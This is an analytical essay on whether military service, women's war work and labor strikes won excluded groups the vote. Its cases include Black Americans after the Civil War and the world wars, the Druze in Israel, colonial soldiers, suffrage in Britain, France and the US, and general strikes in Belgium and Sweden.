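Black men made up about a tenth of the Union army in the American Civil War. A minority of that size can rarely decide a war by refusing to fight, and its members risk harsh punishment if they refuse. Yet leaders of excluded groups have often urged their followers to enlist because they believed service would earn them rights later.

Military service can help an excluded group even when the state could have managed without its men. Their service is evidence against the charge that they are disloyal, and officials are embarrassed to have to explain why a man may die for the country but not vote in it. Soldiers may also come home with skills, contacts and confidence that help them organize. A government short of recruits has to offer something during the war, but veterans can cite their sacrifice for decades afterward.

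### The Union army and the Fifteenth Amendment

Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, urged Black men to join the army in a speech in Philadelphia in July 1863. He argued that once a Black man had a musket on his shoulder and "U.S." on his uniform, nobody could deny that he had earned citizenship.

The army turned Black volunteers away in 1861 because a 1792 law excluded them and President Lincoln's government feared that arming them would drive the slave states still in the Union to secede. The National Archives' *Black Soldiers in the U.S. Military During the Civil War* attributes the 1862 change in policy to falling white enlistment, the army's need for men and the growing number of people who had escaped slavery. By the end of the war, about 179,000 Black men had served in the army and 19,000 in the navy. Nearly 40,000 Black soldiers died, three-quarters of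 them from disease.

The need for soldiers therefore opened the army to Black men and gave Lincoln a strong reason to free slaves in Confederate territory. It also gave Black soldiers some leverage over their pay. They received $7 a month after a deduction for clothing, while white soldiers received $13. Men in two Massachusetts regiments refused any pay until it was equal, and in June 1864 Congress granted equal pay and backdated it. But the army executed William Walker, a Black sergeant who had led his company in a protest over unequal pay.

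Black men gained the vote later, when the army no longer needed them. In April 1865 Lincoln suggested giving it to those who had served and those he called "very intelligent". The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, went further by prohibiting the states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Supporters of Black suffrage did cite military service. The political scientist Krebs, in *Fighting for Rights* (2006), quotes a Black delegate to Arkansas's 1868 constitutional convention who asked whether his people had gained no rights "by the sacrifice of our brethren".

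Party interest probably mattered more. In 1867 Republicans in Congress required most former Confederate states to let Black men vote, because white Southerners would otherwise have returned the Republicans' opponents to power. In the North, where the party had fewer Black votes to gain, voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Ohio and Kansas rejected Black suffrage between 1865 and 1867, although Black soldiers' sacrifice was recent and well known. Southern states later took the vote away from most Black men who had gained it.

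### Closing ranks in 1918

Parker (2015) notes in *Fighting for Equality* that the great advances in Black rights, in 1865–76 and 1964–65, followed wars in which many Black Americans had served and leaders had emphasized democratic values. He adds that substantial movements were demanding change. The First World War met these conditions at least partly, but no such advance followed it.

President Wilson said the United States was fighting the First World War to make the world safe for democracy. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) campaigned for Black men to be included in the draft, and the army inducted about 368,000 of them. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, urged readers in 1918 to forget their special grievances and "close ranks" with white Americans. Opponents of Black rights also expected military service to strengthen Black Americans'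 claim to those rights. The War Horse's *Black US Military Veterans Face Enemies at Home and at War* quotes Senator James Vardaman of Mississippi, who warned in 1917 that a Black man with military training would soon conclude that "his political rights must be respected".

The army needed Black men, but it could limit the claim to rights they gained by serving. It put nearly 90 percent of Black draftees to work as laborers, and white officers called many of those who fought cowards. In the summer of 1919, race riots broke out in more than 26 cities. White mobs lynched at least 13 Black veterans that year, some for wearing their uniforms. The House of Representatives passed a federal bill against lynching in 1922, but Southern senators blocked it. According to Krebs, Warren Harding told an NAACP leader during his 1920 presidential campaign that raising such issues would lose the Republicans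 more votes than it gained them.

### What the draft lottery shows

Although the government conceded almost nothing, the war seems to have changed many of the men who served. NAACP membership rose from 6,000 in 1914 to 90,000 in 1920. In *Vanguard* (2025), the economists Ang and Chinoy tested whether military service caused some of this growth.

The draft of 1917 offers a better test of how service affected political activity than a simple comparison of veterans with other men, because men who served might have been more active anyway. Each local draft board gave its registrants serial numbers. Officials in Washington then drew numbers from a glass jar, and the order of the draw determined who would be called first. Two similar Black men registered with the same board could therefore have very different chances of serving by luck alone.

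Many men obtained exemptions, so an early number did not guarantee service. Men with the earliest numbers were about 10 percentage points more likely to serve than men with the latest. In a group of 10,000 men with the earliest numbers, about 1,000 more would therefore serve than in a group of 10,000 with the latest. If the first group also had 28 more men who joined the NAACP, service would have raised the chance of joining by 28 in 1,000, or 2.8 percentage points.

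Ang and Chinoy found that about 1.6 percent of Black men who did not serve later joined the NAACP, compared with an estimated 4.4 percent of those who served because of the draft lottery. Across all Black draftees, that difference amounts to about 10,000 additional members. Veterans made up 15 percent of the organization's male members but only 8 percent of Black men.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Ang and Chinoy could match only a quarter of the draft cards to the 1930 census, and they acknowledge that missing service records can make the estimate too large. The figure of 10,000 also assumes that the draft affected other soldiers as much as it affected the men whose service depended on the lottery. But the effect remained positive when they matched the records in other ways and measured service differently.

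The evidence suggests that many of these men joined the NAACP because they were angry about how the army had treated them. The effect of service was largest for men whose draft boards had discriminated most against Black registrants. It was also large for men sent to camps that denied Black soldiers training and promotion, and small at less discriminatory camps. Veterans of the 92nd Division, whose American commanders treated them with contempt, joined more often than veterans of the 93rd, who fought under the French. The comparisons between camps and divisions are weaker evidence, because luck alone did not determine where a man was sent. It is less likely that the army taught these men to organize, since they received little training and service did not noticeably improve their literacy, employment or income.

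### Veterans in the postwar South

In his study of Black veterans in the South after the Second World War, Parker puts more weight on pride and confidence. According to the University of Washington's *Black veterans were vital in the civil rights movement* (2009), he argues that their sacrifice made them feel entitled to full citizenship, and that military experience gave them the confidence to demand it. Medgar Evers, who had served in France, tried to vote in Mississippi in 1946 with several other veterans, but armed white men turned them away. He later ran the NAACP's work in the state.

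Parker's book draws on interviews and survey data, which can show what veterans believed and how active they were more clearly than what made them active. As he pointed out in *When Politics Becomes Protest* (2009), veterans were often leading members of Black civic organizations, so those organizations, rather than the army, may have drawn them into politics. Because no lottery decided who served, it is also harder to rule out that bolder men were more likely to serve. A veteran could both resent his treatment and feel more able to resist it, so anger and confidence are compatible explanations.

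### From the Double V to the order of 1948

In 1942 the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a Black newspaper, called for a "Double V", meaning victory over fascism abroad and over racism at home. Krebs finds that the campaign had softened into more conventional patriotism by the end of that year.

The main wartime concession on jobs came in 1941, before the United States entered the war. The union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass march on Washington, and President Roosevelt responded by banning discrimination in the defense industries and creating a committee to enforce the ban. The most important gain in voting rights came from the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1944 that the Democratic Party in Texas could not exclude Black voters from its primaries. In much of the South, the Democratic primary effectively decided the election.

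The US Army remained segregated throughout the Second World War, except in some infantry companies. When it ran short of infantry in the winter of 1944–45, it placed about 2,500 Black volunteers in platoons that served alongside white platoons in the same companies. It broke up these mixed companies after Germany surrendered.

President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in July 1948, in peacetime. He faced a close election in November and needed Black votes in the industrial North. His government also worried that segregation helped Soviet propaganda. A. Philip Randolph was threatening to lead a campaign of draft refusal unless Truman acted by August, when the first men were due to be called up under a new draft. The threat may have been a bluff, and other prominent Black leaders did not endorse it, but it would have meant little if the army had not wanted conscripts.

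Army leaders resisted Truman's desegregation order until the Korean War. By 1951 white units in Korea were short of men while Black units had more than they could use, so commanders began to mix them. Military need thus did more to get the order carried out than to get it issued. Integrated service did not bring the vote to Black Southerners, most of whom remained unregistered until the 1960s. Krebs doubts that the order even inspired the civil rights movement, because its local organizers were responding mainly to conditions in the South.

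### When officials have no good answer

Krebs argues that an appeal to military service works when it leaves politicians with no acceptable reply. They may not be persuaded, but refusing would force them to contradict their own statements about citizenship in front of people whose opinion matters to them. He calls this rhetorical coercion. It is most likely where people hold a republican idea of citizenship, in which rights reward contribution to the community, rather than a liberal one, in which people have rights whether or not they serve.

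His main example is Israel, which has conscripted Druze men since 1956. The Druze are a small Arabic-speaking religious minority. Most of Israel's other Arab citizens, who are Muslim or Christian, do not have to serve.

| Group | Main argument | Answer available to politicians | Result, according to Krebs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druze in Israel | Equal duties deserve equal rights | None that fitted their own view of citizenship | Many promises, kept slowly and in part |
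| Muslim and Christian Arabs in Israel | A democracy owes its citizens equality | Those who don't serve can't expect the same benefits | Few gains until their votes mattered in the 1980s |
| Black Americans after 1918 | We fought for the country | They could ignore the claim, because most white voters did | Almost nothing |
| Black Americans after 1945 | Everyone has equal rights, and racism helps the Soviet Union | Civil rights are a matter for the states | Presidential action, but Congress blocked new laws |

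The Druze had few votes, low incomes and weak organizations, so ordinary political strength does not easily explain their success. The Hebrew-language press reported their complaints sympathetically. In 1967 Prime Minister Levi Eshkol promised to end the separate administration of Druze affairs, though little changed until the mid-1970s. Muslim and Christian citizens were more numerous and better organized, but they won significant concessions only when close elections after 1977 made the main parties compete for their support.

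The comparison leaves other explanations open. Israeli governments also had a strategic interest in keeping the Druze apart from other Arabs, which could explain both conscription and the concessions. *Band of Brothers or Band of Others?* objects that the Druze are hard to compare with Black Americans, who in 1945 were less than a century out of slavery. The argument that Black claims failed after 1918 because white Americans had a racial idea of citizenship could also be circular if the main evidence for that idea is that the claims failed.

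Even the Druze have had limited success in using military service to gain equal rights. Halabi interviewed Druze about conscription for *The Druze in the Army* and concluded that it had strengthened young people's Israeli identity without giving them equal rights. In 2018 Israel passed a law defining itself as the nation-state of the Jewish people, and tens of thousands of Druze and their supporters protested that it made Druze second-class citizens.

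### Soldiers from the colonies

France recruited about 170,000 West Africans during the First World War, and around 30,000 of them died. In 1914 voters in four coastal towns in Senegal elected Blaise Diagne, the first Black African to sit in the French parliament. People born in these towns could already vote, but officials disputed whether they were citizens. Diagne argued that they should serve on the same terms as Frenchmen, and laws of 1915 and 1916 made them liable for regular military service and confirmed their citizenship.

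Most West African soldiers came from outside these towns and had no vote. Recruiters often took them by force, which helped provoke a large revolt in 1915 in what is now Burkina Faso and Mali. In 1918 the French government sent Diagne to find more men, and he recruited over 60,000 by offering benefits, including easier access to citizenship for decorated soldiers. Few received it, and in 1919 France made conscription permanent in West Africa. The army needed both groups, but only the townspeople had a deputy who could use that need to get a law passed. Most of the others did not become citizens until 1946, and even then they did not get an equal vote.

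India sent more than a million men overseas in the First World War, and about 74,000 died. In August 1917 Britain promised to develop self-government there gradually, partly because of India's contribution to the war and partly because the main Hindu-led and Muslim parties had jointly demanded self-government the year before. A reform in 1919 gave roughly 5 million of British India's nearly 250 million people a vote in provincial elections. Most qualified through property or taxes, but the rules also admitted many retired soldiers. British governors kept control of the police and finance.

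In March 1919 the government extended its wartime power to detain people without trial. Protests followed in Punjab, the province that had supplied the most soldiers, and in April troops fired on an unarmed crowd in Amritsar, killing 379 people by the official count. Mohandas Gandhi had toured villages in 1918 to find recruits for the British army, hoping service would bring India closer to self-government. In 1920 he persuaded the Indian National Congress to stop cooperating with the government, and the Congress program asked Indians not to volunteer for service in Mesopotamia.

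## Women's war work and women's suffrage

On September 30, 1918, President Wilson asked the US Senate to pass a constitutional amendment giving women the vote. He said the country had "made partners of the women in this war" and could not let them share only in the sacrifice and toil. Ticchi and Vindigni quote the speech to support their view that women gained the vote in return for their part in total war, for instance by replacing men in factories. They add that American suffragists threatened to reduce their war effort if women did not get the vote.

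Their theory of soldiers fits factory workers poorly because it explains the vote as a way to motivate people whose effort is hard to observe. A foreman can count the shells a woman fills, and her employer can pay her by the shell. The amendment also fell two votes short in the Senate the day after Wilson's speech, while American troops were still fighting in France. Congress passed it in June 1919, seven months after the armistice. According to *Women and the War Effort*, a study of the amendment's timing, Wilson also hoped that women's votes would keep his Democratic Party in power.

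### Two clusters of dates

At the start of 1893, women could not vote for a national parliament anywhere in the world (Oxford University Press, 2019). The *Online Appendix for The Suffragist Peace*, which accompanies a study of women's suffrage and war, lists suffrage dates for 198 countries. Only four gave women the vote before 1915. About 25 did so between 1915 and 1920, and another 37 between 1944 and 1949.

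These clusters contain very different cases. The later cluster includes Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica, where women did little war work, and newly independent states such as Pakistan and Israel. The earlier cluster includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Czechoslovakia, new states that emerged from fallen empires and had to decide who could vote. In Germany and Austria, Social Democrats came to power in the revolutions of November 1918. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, they gave women the vote partly to calm the unrest, even though they feared women would vote for conservatives.

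In all the new states and revolutions of 1918, the war mattered because it had destroyed the old governments. That isn't evidence that women bargained with a government that needed their labor.

### Britain's age limit

The British Parliament took up electoral reform for the sake of men, even though Britain should be a good case for the theory, since its government survived the war and hundreds of thousands of women worked in munitions. A man normally had to live at the same address for a year to qualify as a voter, and millions of soldiers and war workers had moved, so an election under the existing rules would have excluded many of the men fighting the war. When ministers began to discuss a new register in early 1916, suffragists insisted that any law adding new voters should include women.

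The government referred the problem to a conference of members from both houses, chaired by the Speaker of the House of Commons. In January 1917 the Speaker's Conference recommended giving the vote to nearly all men and, by a majority, to some women, with a minimum age of 30 or 35. The Commons approved women's suffrage that June by 385 votes to 55, and the Representation of the People Act became law in February 1918.

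| Group | Minimum age | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 21 | Six months' residence |
| Men who had served in the war | 19 | Military or similar service |
| Women | 30 | Being a local government elector or married to one, or holding a university degree |

To be a local government elector, a woman had to occupy a home of her own, or land or premises worth at least £5 a year. About 8.5 million women qualified, compared with nearly 13 million men. Many munitions workers were in their twenties, too young to qualify. Women's organizations campaigned unsuccessfully for Parliament to include at least the industrial workers. In November 1918 another law allowed women to stand for Parliament at 21, so a 25-year-old munitions worker could run for a seat but could not vote.

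Giving women the vote on equal terms with men would have made them a majority of the electorate, since they outnumbered men even before the war killed some 700,000 British soldiers. Older women, most of them married, seemed likely to balance the votes of newly enfranchised working-class men. The minimum age of 30 fits a reward for sacrifice slightly better than a reward for factory work, because women over 30 were more likely to have a husband or son at the front. But a 40-year-old housewife could vote even if she had done nothing for the war, while a servant of the same age who lived in her employer's house usually could not.

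The House of Commons had already supported women's suffrage before the war, so war work also can't have been what won it over. In 1911 it backed a limited bill by 255 votes to 88. Such bills failed because each party feared the other would gain from them, and because H. H. Asquith, the prime minister until December 1916, opposed the reform. Irish Nationalists had helped defeat the 1912 bill to protect their plan for Home Rule, which was no longer at stake in 1917. By then the House of Lords had lost its veto, and under a coalition government no party had to take the risk alone. The militant suffragettes had stopped attacking property in 1914, so MPs could vote for reform without seeming to give in to violence.

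In March 1917, Asquith told the Commons that he had changed his mind about women's suffrage, saying that women had worked out their own salvation during the war. He may have been sincere, but he also needed a respectable reason to abandon a position he had defended for years.

### The same work without the vote, and the vote without the work

Other countries help to separate war work from everything else that happened around 1918.

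| Country | First national vote for women | Part in the world wars before the reform | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1893 | None | Mass petitions; the upper house agreed by two votes |
| Finland | 1906 | None | A general strike; women and poorer men gained the vote together |
| Denmark | 1915 | Neutral | A new constitution that also gave more men the vote |
| Netherlands, Sweden | 1919 | Neutral | Wider reform, with revolutions in nearby countries |
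| France | 1944 | Heavy war work from 1914 to 1918 | The Senate blocked reform between the wars |
| Switzerland | 1971 | Neutral in both wars | Male voters had to agree in a referendum |

New Zealand and Finland show that women could win the vote without a war. The neutral states are weaker evidence because the First World War disrupted their politics too, though women there had not replaced millions of absent soldiers.

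France is the most serious problem for the theory. When the war began, Marguerite de Witt Schlumberger, the president of the French Union for Women's Suffrage, told members to set aside their own political rights and serve the country. She sent five sons to the war (Siegel 2023, *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*). By the end of the war, more than 400,000 French women were working in arms factories. The Chamber of Deputies voted overwhelmingly for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922 and blocked later attempts. Many senators belonged to the anticlerical Radical party and expected women to vote as their priests advised. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government gave women the vote by decree in April 1944, and they first used it in 1945.

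Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by two to one in a 1959 referendum, after parliament had proposed it, and accepted it by about the same margin in 1971. A party leader who supports women's suffrage can hope to win women's votes later, while an ordinary man who votes for it in a referendum only gives up part of his own influence.

### Votes for soldiers' relatives

Canada and Belgium explicitly gave some women the vote as a reward for the war, but chose them by what their relatives had done. In September 1917, ahead of an election over conscription, Canadian Prime Minister Robert Borden's government gave the vote to military nurses and to the wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters of soldiers who had served overseas. It also took the vote away from many citizens born in enemy countries. A munitions worker with no relative in the army did not get the vote. Borden expected soldiers'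 families to support sending reinforcements, and he won the election in December. Most other women gained the federal vote in 1918. Teele cites this reform as a case of conservatives claiming credit for a change they knew was coming.

In 1919 Belgium gave the vote to widows and mothers of men killed in the war, and to women whom the German occupiers had imprisoned for political reasons. Other Belgian women did not get the vote until 1948. The *Online Appendix* shows that few women can have qualified in 1919, since Belgium had about 38,170 military deaths in a population of about 7.7 million. The Catholic party wanted votes for all women because it expected most of them to support it, and the Liberals and Socialists resisted for the same reason. The parties agreed on the women whom it would have been most embarrassing to refuse. A widow lost her vote if she remarried, which suggests that legislators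 saw her as voting in her dead husband's place.

### Measuring the effect of war

Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, examined the pattern across countries in the twentieth century. He used survival analysis to estimate what raised the chance of reform over time in countries where women could not yet vote. Countries that had fought an external war were more than twice as likely to give women the vote in the period that followed, even when he controlled for other common explanations. For example, if the chance in an ordinary year had been 2 percent, it would have risen above 4 percent after a war.

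Teele points out that European countries and the Second World War account for much of this correlation. Several of those reforms followed defeat, occupation or a change of regime. Hicks himself found evidence consistent with explanations based on national unity, ideological fervor and a wish to impress other countries. These explanations could hold even if women had withheld nothing and had not worked in factories.

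The best evidence that war work increased support for women's suffrage comes from the United States. *The Political Economy of Women's Suffrage and World War I* (Arnsbarger 2023) compares how each congressional district's representative voted in January 1915, when the House rejected women's suffrage, and in May 1919, when it approved the amendment. It then relates the change in votes to the change in the share of women in paid work between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. Where the change in women's paid work was 3.65 percentage points higher, support for the amendment was about 14 points higher.

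The result is harder to interpret than it sounds because the average share of women in paid work fell from 15.9 to 13.4 percent. In no district did the share rise by more than 2.2 percentage points, so Arnsbarger is mostly comparing districts where women's employment fell a little with districts where it fell a lot. Many women had lost their wartime jobs by January 1920, and the two censuses counted unpaid family workers differently. The effect remained when Arnsbarger left out those workers or the whole South. Arnsbarger also used each district's prewar industries to predict how many women the war drew into paid work, and the estimated effect was then about twice as large.

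She then looked at referendums in New York and Michigan, where men had rejected women's suffrage before the United States entered the war and accepted it afterward. Each additional point in women's employment was associated with a rise of about 0.7 points in the yes vote. This is evidence that war work changed some men's minds, since voters, unlike politicians, had no seats to defend. But New York's yes vote rose by about 11 points between 1915 and 1917, and small differences in employment between counties can explain only a little of that. Either news of women's war work or the suffragists' campaign could have swayed men throughout the state.

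War also affected women's own demand for the vote. *Missing Men and Women's Demand for Political Representation* (Boelmann and Stapper, 2026) studies Germany, where the number of counties with a suffrage club fell from 108 to 85 after the emperor called for a halt to political disputes. It compares the quarter of counties that lost the most men with the quarter that lost the fewest. Women in the counties that lost the most men were 3.8 percentage points more likely to keep a club open, an increase of 37 percent over the usual rate.

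The effect was only modestly larger where women's employment had risen sharply. It came entirely from places with a branch of the National Women's Service, in which middle-class women ran war relief. If this is right, the women who learned to lead in public mattered more to the movement than those who took factory jobs. The Gotham Center's *Suffrage and the War* makes a similar argument about New York, where wartime campaigning forced suffragists to choose between pacifism and patriotism and made them politically tougher.

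### Whose votes would they be?

Teele's own explanation covers countries where some men could already vote. A party that fears losing the next election has a reason to enfranchise women if it thinks they will support it. A strong suffrage movement gives the party information about how women might vote and an organization that can bring them to the polls. This helps explain why some parties suddenly reversed their position. The Liberal party in the Canadian province of Québec, for instance, enfranchised women when it hoped to win with their votes. It also explains why governments of the left, center and right were about equally likely to pass the reform in the 32 countries for which Teele has data. In Chile, for example, conservatives thought Catholic women would vote for them.

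The account can become as circular as theories based on fear, but France, Belgium and Chile are convincing cases because politicians on both sides made similar predictions about how women would vote before they acted. The role of the suffrage movement is harder to test because there are no good figures comparing its size across countries. Turkey also enfranchised women without a large movement.

Expecting to win women's votes may not have been enough either. Castillo argues in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America* that politicians who enfranchised women before the Second World War had to both expect an electoral gain and accept the change in relations between the sexes. In most countries these motives conflicted. Braun and Kvasnicka found in *Men, Women, and the Ballot* that American states and territories gave women the vote sooner where women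 were scarce, as in the West, perhaps because a small group of new voters threatened men's power less. War made men scarcer instead, which may be why British MPs set a higher age limit for women than for men.

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* tests extensions of the vote to poorer classes and to women separately, using worldwide data since the first representative institutions. He concludes from the statistics and from politicians' own statements that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, and to women for electoral reasons. The distinction fits Britain and Canada well, but it is less clear in Finland or Germany, where women gained the vote in the same upheaval that brought working-class men to power.

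### Cause, occasion or justification

Until at least the 1980s, many historians described the vote as a reward for women's war service. More recent comparative research treats the war as a possible catalyst. In Britain, the war created an occasion for reform by making the old electoral register useless, and women's work then gave former opponents a justification for voting yes. In the United States, women's work probably contributed to reform by winning over some voters and congressmen. It achieved little in France, where a party with the power to block reform expected to lose from it.

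Governments rarely seem to have feared that women would stop working unless they got the vote. Most suffrage organizations supported the war effort, and employers expected to give women's jobs back to men after the war. Women came closest to bargaining with real leverage in Russia. In March 1917 women textile workers in the capital went on strike over bread shortages and called men out of the metalworks to join them. The strike grew into the revolution that overthrew the Tsar. Tens of thousands of women then marched to demand the vote from the new government, which granted it in July.

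## Workers who could stop production

The Russian textile workers' strike of March 1917 helped bring down the Tsar by filling the streets with protesters, rather than by causing a shortage of cloth. In principle, a strike can also put pressure on rulers through lost production alone, even if the strikers stay at home, but it is hard to find a case where this won people the vote.

### From the workplace to the ballot

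Workers gain political leverage from being needed only under certain conditions. A stoppage has to cause losses that employers can't recover by selling from stock or working overtime later. Employers must also be unable to replace the strikers quickly or use the law to bind them to their jobs. The strikers have to act together, which is easier for thousands of miners in neighboring villages than for laborers scattered over farms, and they need something to live on during the strike. The stoppage also has to put pressure on the government, for instance through employers who press ministers to settle.

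*Sweden*, a handbook of official statistics, cites an investigation of labor disputes in the early twentieth century. The investigation found that workers were much less successful when they had no organization, and the same was generally true of employers.

A few workers can sometimes do more damage than thousands. A hypothetical coalfield has 100 pits, each employing 100 miners, and sells coal worth 100,000 francs a day. All the coal leaves through one railway junction staffed by 40 signalmen. The union pays each striker 3 francs a day.

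| Who strikes | Strikers | Sales lost per day | Loss per striker | Strike pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pit | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
| Every pit | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 30,000 |
| The junction | 40 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 120 |

A fund of 60,000 francs would support the 10,000 miners for two days or the 40 signalmen for 500 days. But the army might find enough men who can work a junction to replace the signalmen, while it could hardly find enough who can cut coal to replace the miners. If the state taxes sales at 5 percent, it loses only 5,000 francs a day, so it can hold out much longer than the mine owners.

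Governments have paid particular attention to workers at such bottlenecks. In October 1910 the French prime minister, Aristide Briand, broke a railway strike by calling the strikers up into the army, which made refusing to work a military offense.

### Belgium and Sweden

Belgian workers held three general strikes for the vote before the First World War, and Swedish workers held one.

| Strike | Strikers | Length | Immediate result |
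|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, April 1893 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 6 days | A vote for every man over 25, with extra votes for some |
| Belgium, April 1902 | About 300,000 | About 10 days | None |
| Sweden, May 1902 | About 95,000 | 3 days | Parliament asked for a reform bill |
| Belgium, April 1913 | 300,000 to 450,000 | About 10 days | A commission to study the question |

The 1893 strike was the smallest of Belgium's strikes for wider suffrage, but it won the most. Until then only men who paid a certain amount of tax could vote. When parliament rejected universal male suffrage on April 11, the Belgian Labour Party, under pressure from coal miners, called a strike. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, strikers blocked streets and destroyed property, and a group of workers beat the mayor of Brussels. Police and troops killed at least 13 people. On April 18 the lower house voted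 119 to 14 for a compromise. The party accepted it as "an instalment", according to *Labour Riots*, a press telegram of the time. The reform multiplied the electorate by ten, but about 500,000 men received two or three votes because of their property, education or family position. Together they could outvote the 850,000 or so who had only one.

The strike probably cost employers little, because it was short and mines in the Centre coalfield were already closing one day a week that year for lack of demand. In *The Result of the Belgian Mass Strikes*, the Dutch Marxist Pannekoek (1913) thought the middle classes had given way out of fear of revolution, and the timing supports him.

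In 1902 the miners again struck first, this time to end the extra votes, and the party followed because it feared losing control of them. Parliament rejected the reform on April 18. That night the civil guard fired into a crowd and killed six people, and the party soon ended the strike to prevent more deaths.

The strike of 1913 comes closest to a test of withheld labor without a threat of revolt. The Labour Party spent months preparing it, and its leaders worked hard to keep it peaceful, according to the historian Deneckere's *De algemene staking in 1913* (1991). They banned evening demonstrations, kept marches small and away from parliament, and arranged concerts and museum visits to keep the strikers occupied. Deneckere quotes a police officer who compared the strikers to a flock of sheep, though there were still some attacks on people who kept working.

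About half of the 700,000 workers in large industry stopped work, according to the database's *Belgian socialists general strike for universal suffrage, 1913*. The port of Antwerp suffered badly, but the railways, trams, gas and electricity kept running. Public employees had no right to strike, which kept many of the workers with the most leverage on the job. The strikers also had little money to cover the 10 to 12 million francs they lost in wages. Those who answered the party's incomplete survey had saved about 413,000 francs, and the party's strike funds added about 537,000. German socialists sent a million marks, but Deneckere doubts that it was ever spent on the strikers.

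The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Belgian envoy in Berlin that he couldn't see what a peaceful strike would achieve. Governments had given in to riots before, he said, but heavy losses for industry would not persuade a government determined to resist to give in.

He was mostly right about the immediate result. Before the strike, Catholic hardliners had stopped the prime minister, Charles de Broqueville, from letting a commission examine the parliamentary franchise. De Broqueville allowed it during the strike, and on April 22 parliament unanimously approved the compromise, after adding a condemnation of the strike. Pannekoek judged that the strikers had won basically nothing.

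Deneckere thinks they achieved more than that. De Broqueville had privately favored reform since June 1912, but he could not say so because he needed every Catholic vote for a law extending conscription. In her view, the strike forced the issue onto parliament's agenda and brought the government closer to its opponents. By June 1914, De Broqueville was planning a new voting system in time for the 1918 elections. Even so, he had first written to the king about reform just after deadly election riots, so his plan was partly a response to disorder. Belgian men gained an equal vote in 1919, after the German occupation. According to 1914-1918-online's *Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Belgium)*, the occupation helped bring the labor movement into national politics.

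The Swedish strike was a short demonstration timed to coincide with a parliamentary debate on the vote. About 95,000 workers took part, mostly in Stockholm and other towns, according to *Sweden*. *Universal Suffrage* (1902), an article in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reports that before the strike ended, both chambers had asked for a bill to be introduced in 1904 that would enfranchise men of 25 who had done their military service. Parliament did not pass a reform until 1907, under the Conservative prime minister Arvid Lindman, and it included proportional representation, which protected the Conservatives from losing most of their seats. Because the law took five more years, the strike can have been only one of its causes.

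It also encouraged employers to form their own national organization, the Olin Foundation notes. In 1909 the employers faced a much larger strike over wages and won. According to *Swedish Workers Stage General Strike Against Wage Cuts 1909*, a depression had left them with unsold goods, so they could wait out the strike. Four years later Lindman advised the Belgian government to tolerate no violence from strikers but to avoid harsh measures.

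### Coal and oil

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal gave workers unusual power over their rulers. Industrial countries depended on coal for most of their energy, and it traveled from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals, so miners, railwaymen or dockers could stop the supply. Miners also worked underground in small groups with little supervision, so they were used to making their own decisions. In the United States between 1881 and 1905, they went on strike at about three times the average rate for workers in major industries.

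In Mitchell's account, the shift to oil weakened this power. Oil needs fewer workers for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines replace railwaymen, and a tanker can sail to another port if dockers strike. Mitchell argues that American officials helped Western Europe switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners' unions.

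This explains well why coal strikes alarmed governments, but less convincingly why workers won the vote. Belgian miners played a leading part in all three strikes, and they won the most when coal was easiest to do without. Coal could also be brought in from abroad. In 1913 the British Labour politician Keir Hardie promised that no British coal would go to Belgium during the strike, and German socialists asked miners in Westphalia not to work overtime, the Auckland Star reported in *The Belgian Stoppage* (1913). Yet within days, large consignments of English and German coal had reached the industrial town of Mons, according to the paper's *Non-Strikers Attacked* (1913).

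Oil workers are not always weak. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million, which did much to bring down the Shah. The regime that replaced him was not a democracy, so even an effective stoppage may give strikers little control over what follows.

### How much did the working class do?

Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens make the best-known argument for workers' role in democratization in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992). They compared countries in Europe and the Americas to find out why richer capitalist countries tend to be democratic. They concluded that industry changes the balance of power between classes. It brings workers together in factories and towns, where they can form unions and parties, and weakens the landlords who depend on cheap, obedient labor. These landlords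 opposed democracy most consistently. Business owners wanted representation for themselves but seldom for their workers, and the middle classes sided with whoever served their interests. Workers pushed most consistently for a vote for everyone, though they usually needed allies.

This theory emphasizes organization, so it does not require anyone to stop production. That fits Belgium, where the Labour Party and its voters had influence for longer than any of its strikes did.

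Ruth Berins Collier agrees that labor often mattered, but in *Paths Toward Democracy* (1999) she finds that its role varied greatly between countries and periods. In Switzerland in 1848, liberals introduced a broad male franchise before there was much of a labor movement. Elsewhere, including Britain, parties extended the vote to win elections, and in some countries labor parties and middle-class allies pushed for reform together. Collier concludes that scholars have exaggerated labor's part in the early reforms and underestimated it in the transitions of the 1970s and 1980s. In Peru, a general strike shut down much of Lima in July 1977, and before the month ended the military government announced elections for a constituent assembly.

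Case studies like these do not show whether labor's successes were typical. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on which social groups dominated movements against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. They expected industrial workers and the urban middle classes to have both a reason to want democracy and the ability to force it. Democracy followed movements led by either group more often than it followed other movements or periods without mass opposition. The pattern was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades.

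When Dahlum and colleagues analysed industrial workers and the middle classes separately and allowed for other explanations, the result for industrial workers held up well, while the evidence for the middle classes was mixed. In an article for the research institute PRIO, they add that movements dominated by peasants rarely led to democratic reform. This is hard to explain if political voice depends only on how essential people's work is, because many of these countries could not have fed themselves without their peasants.

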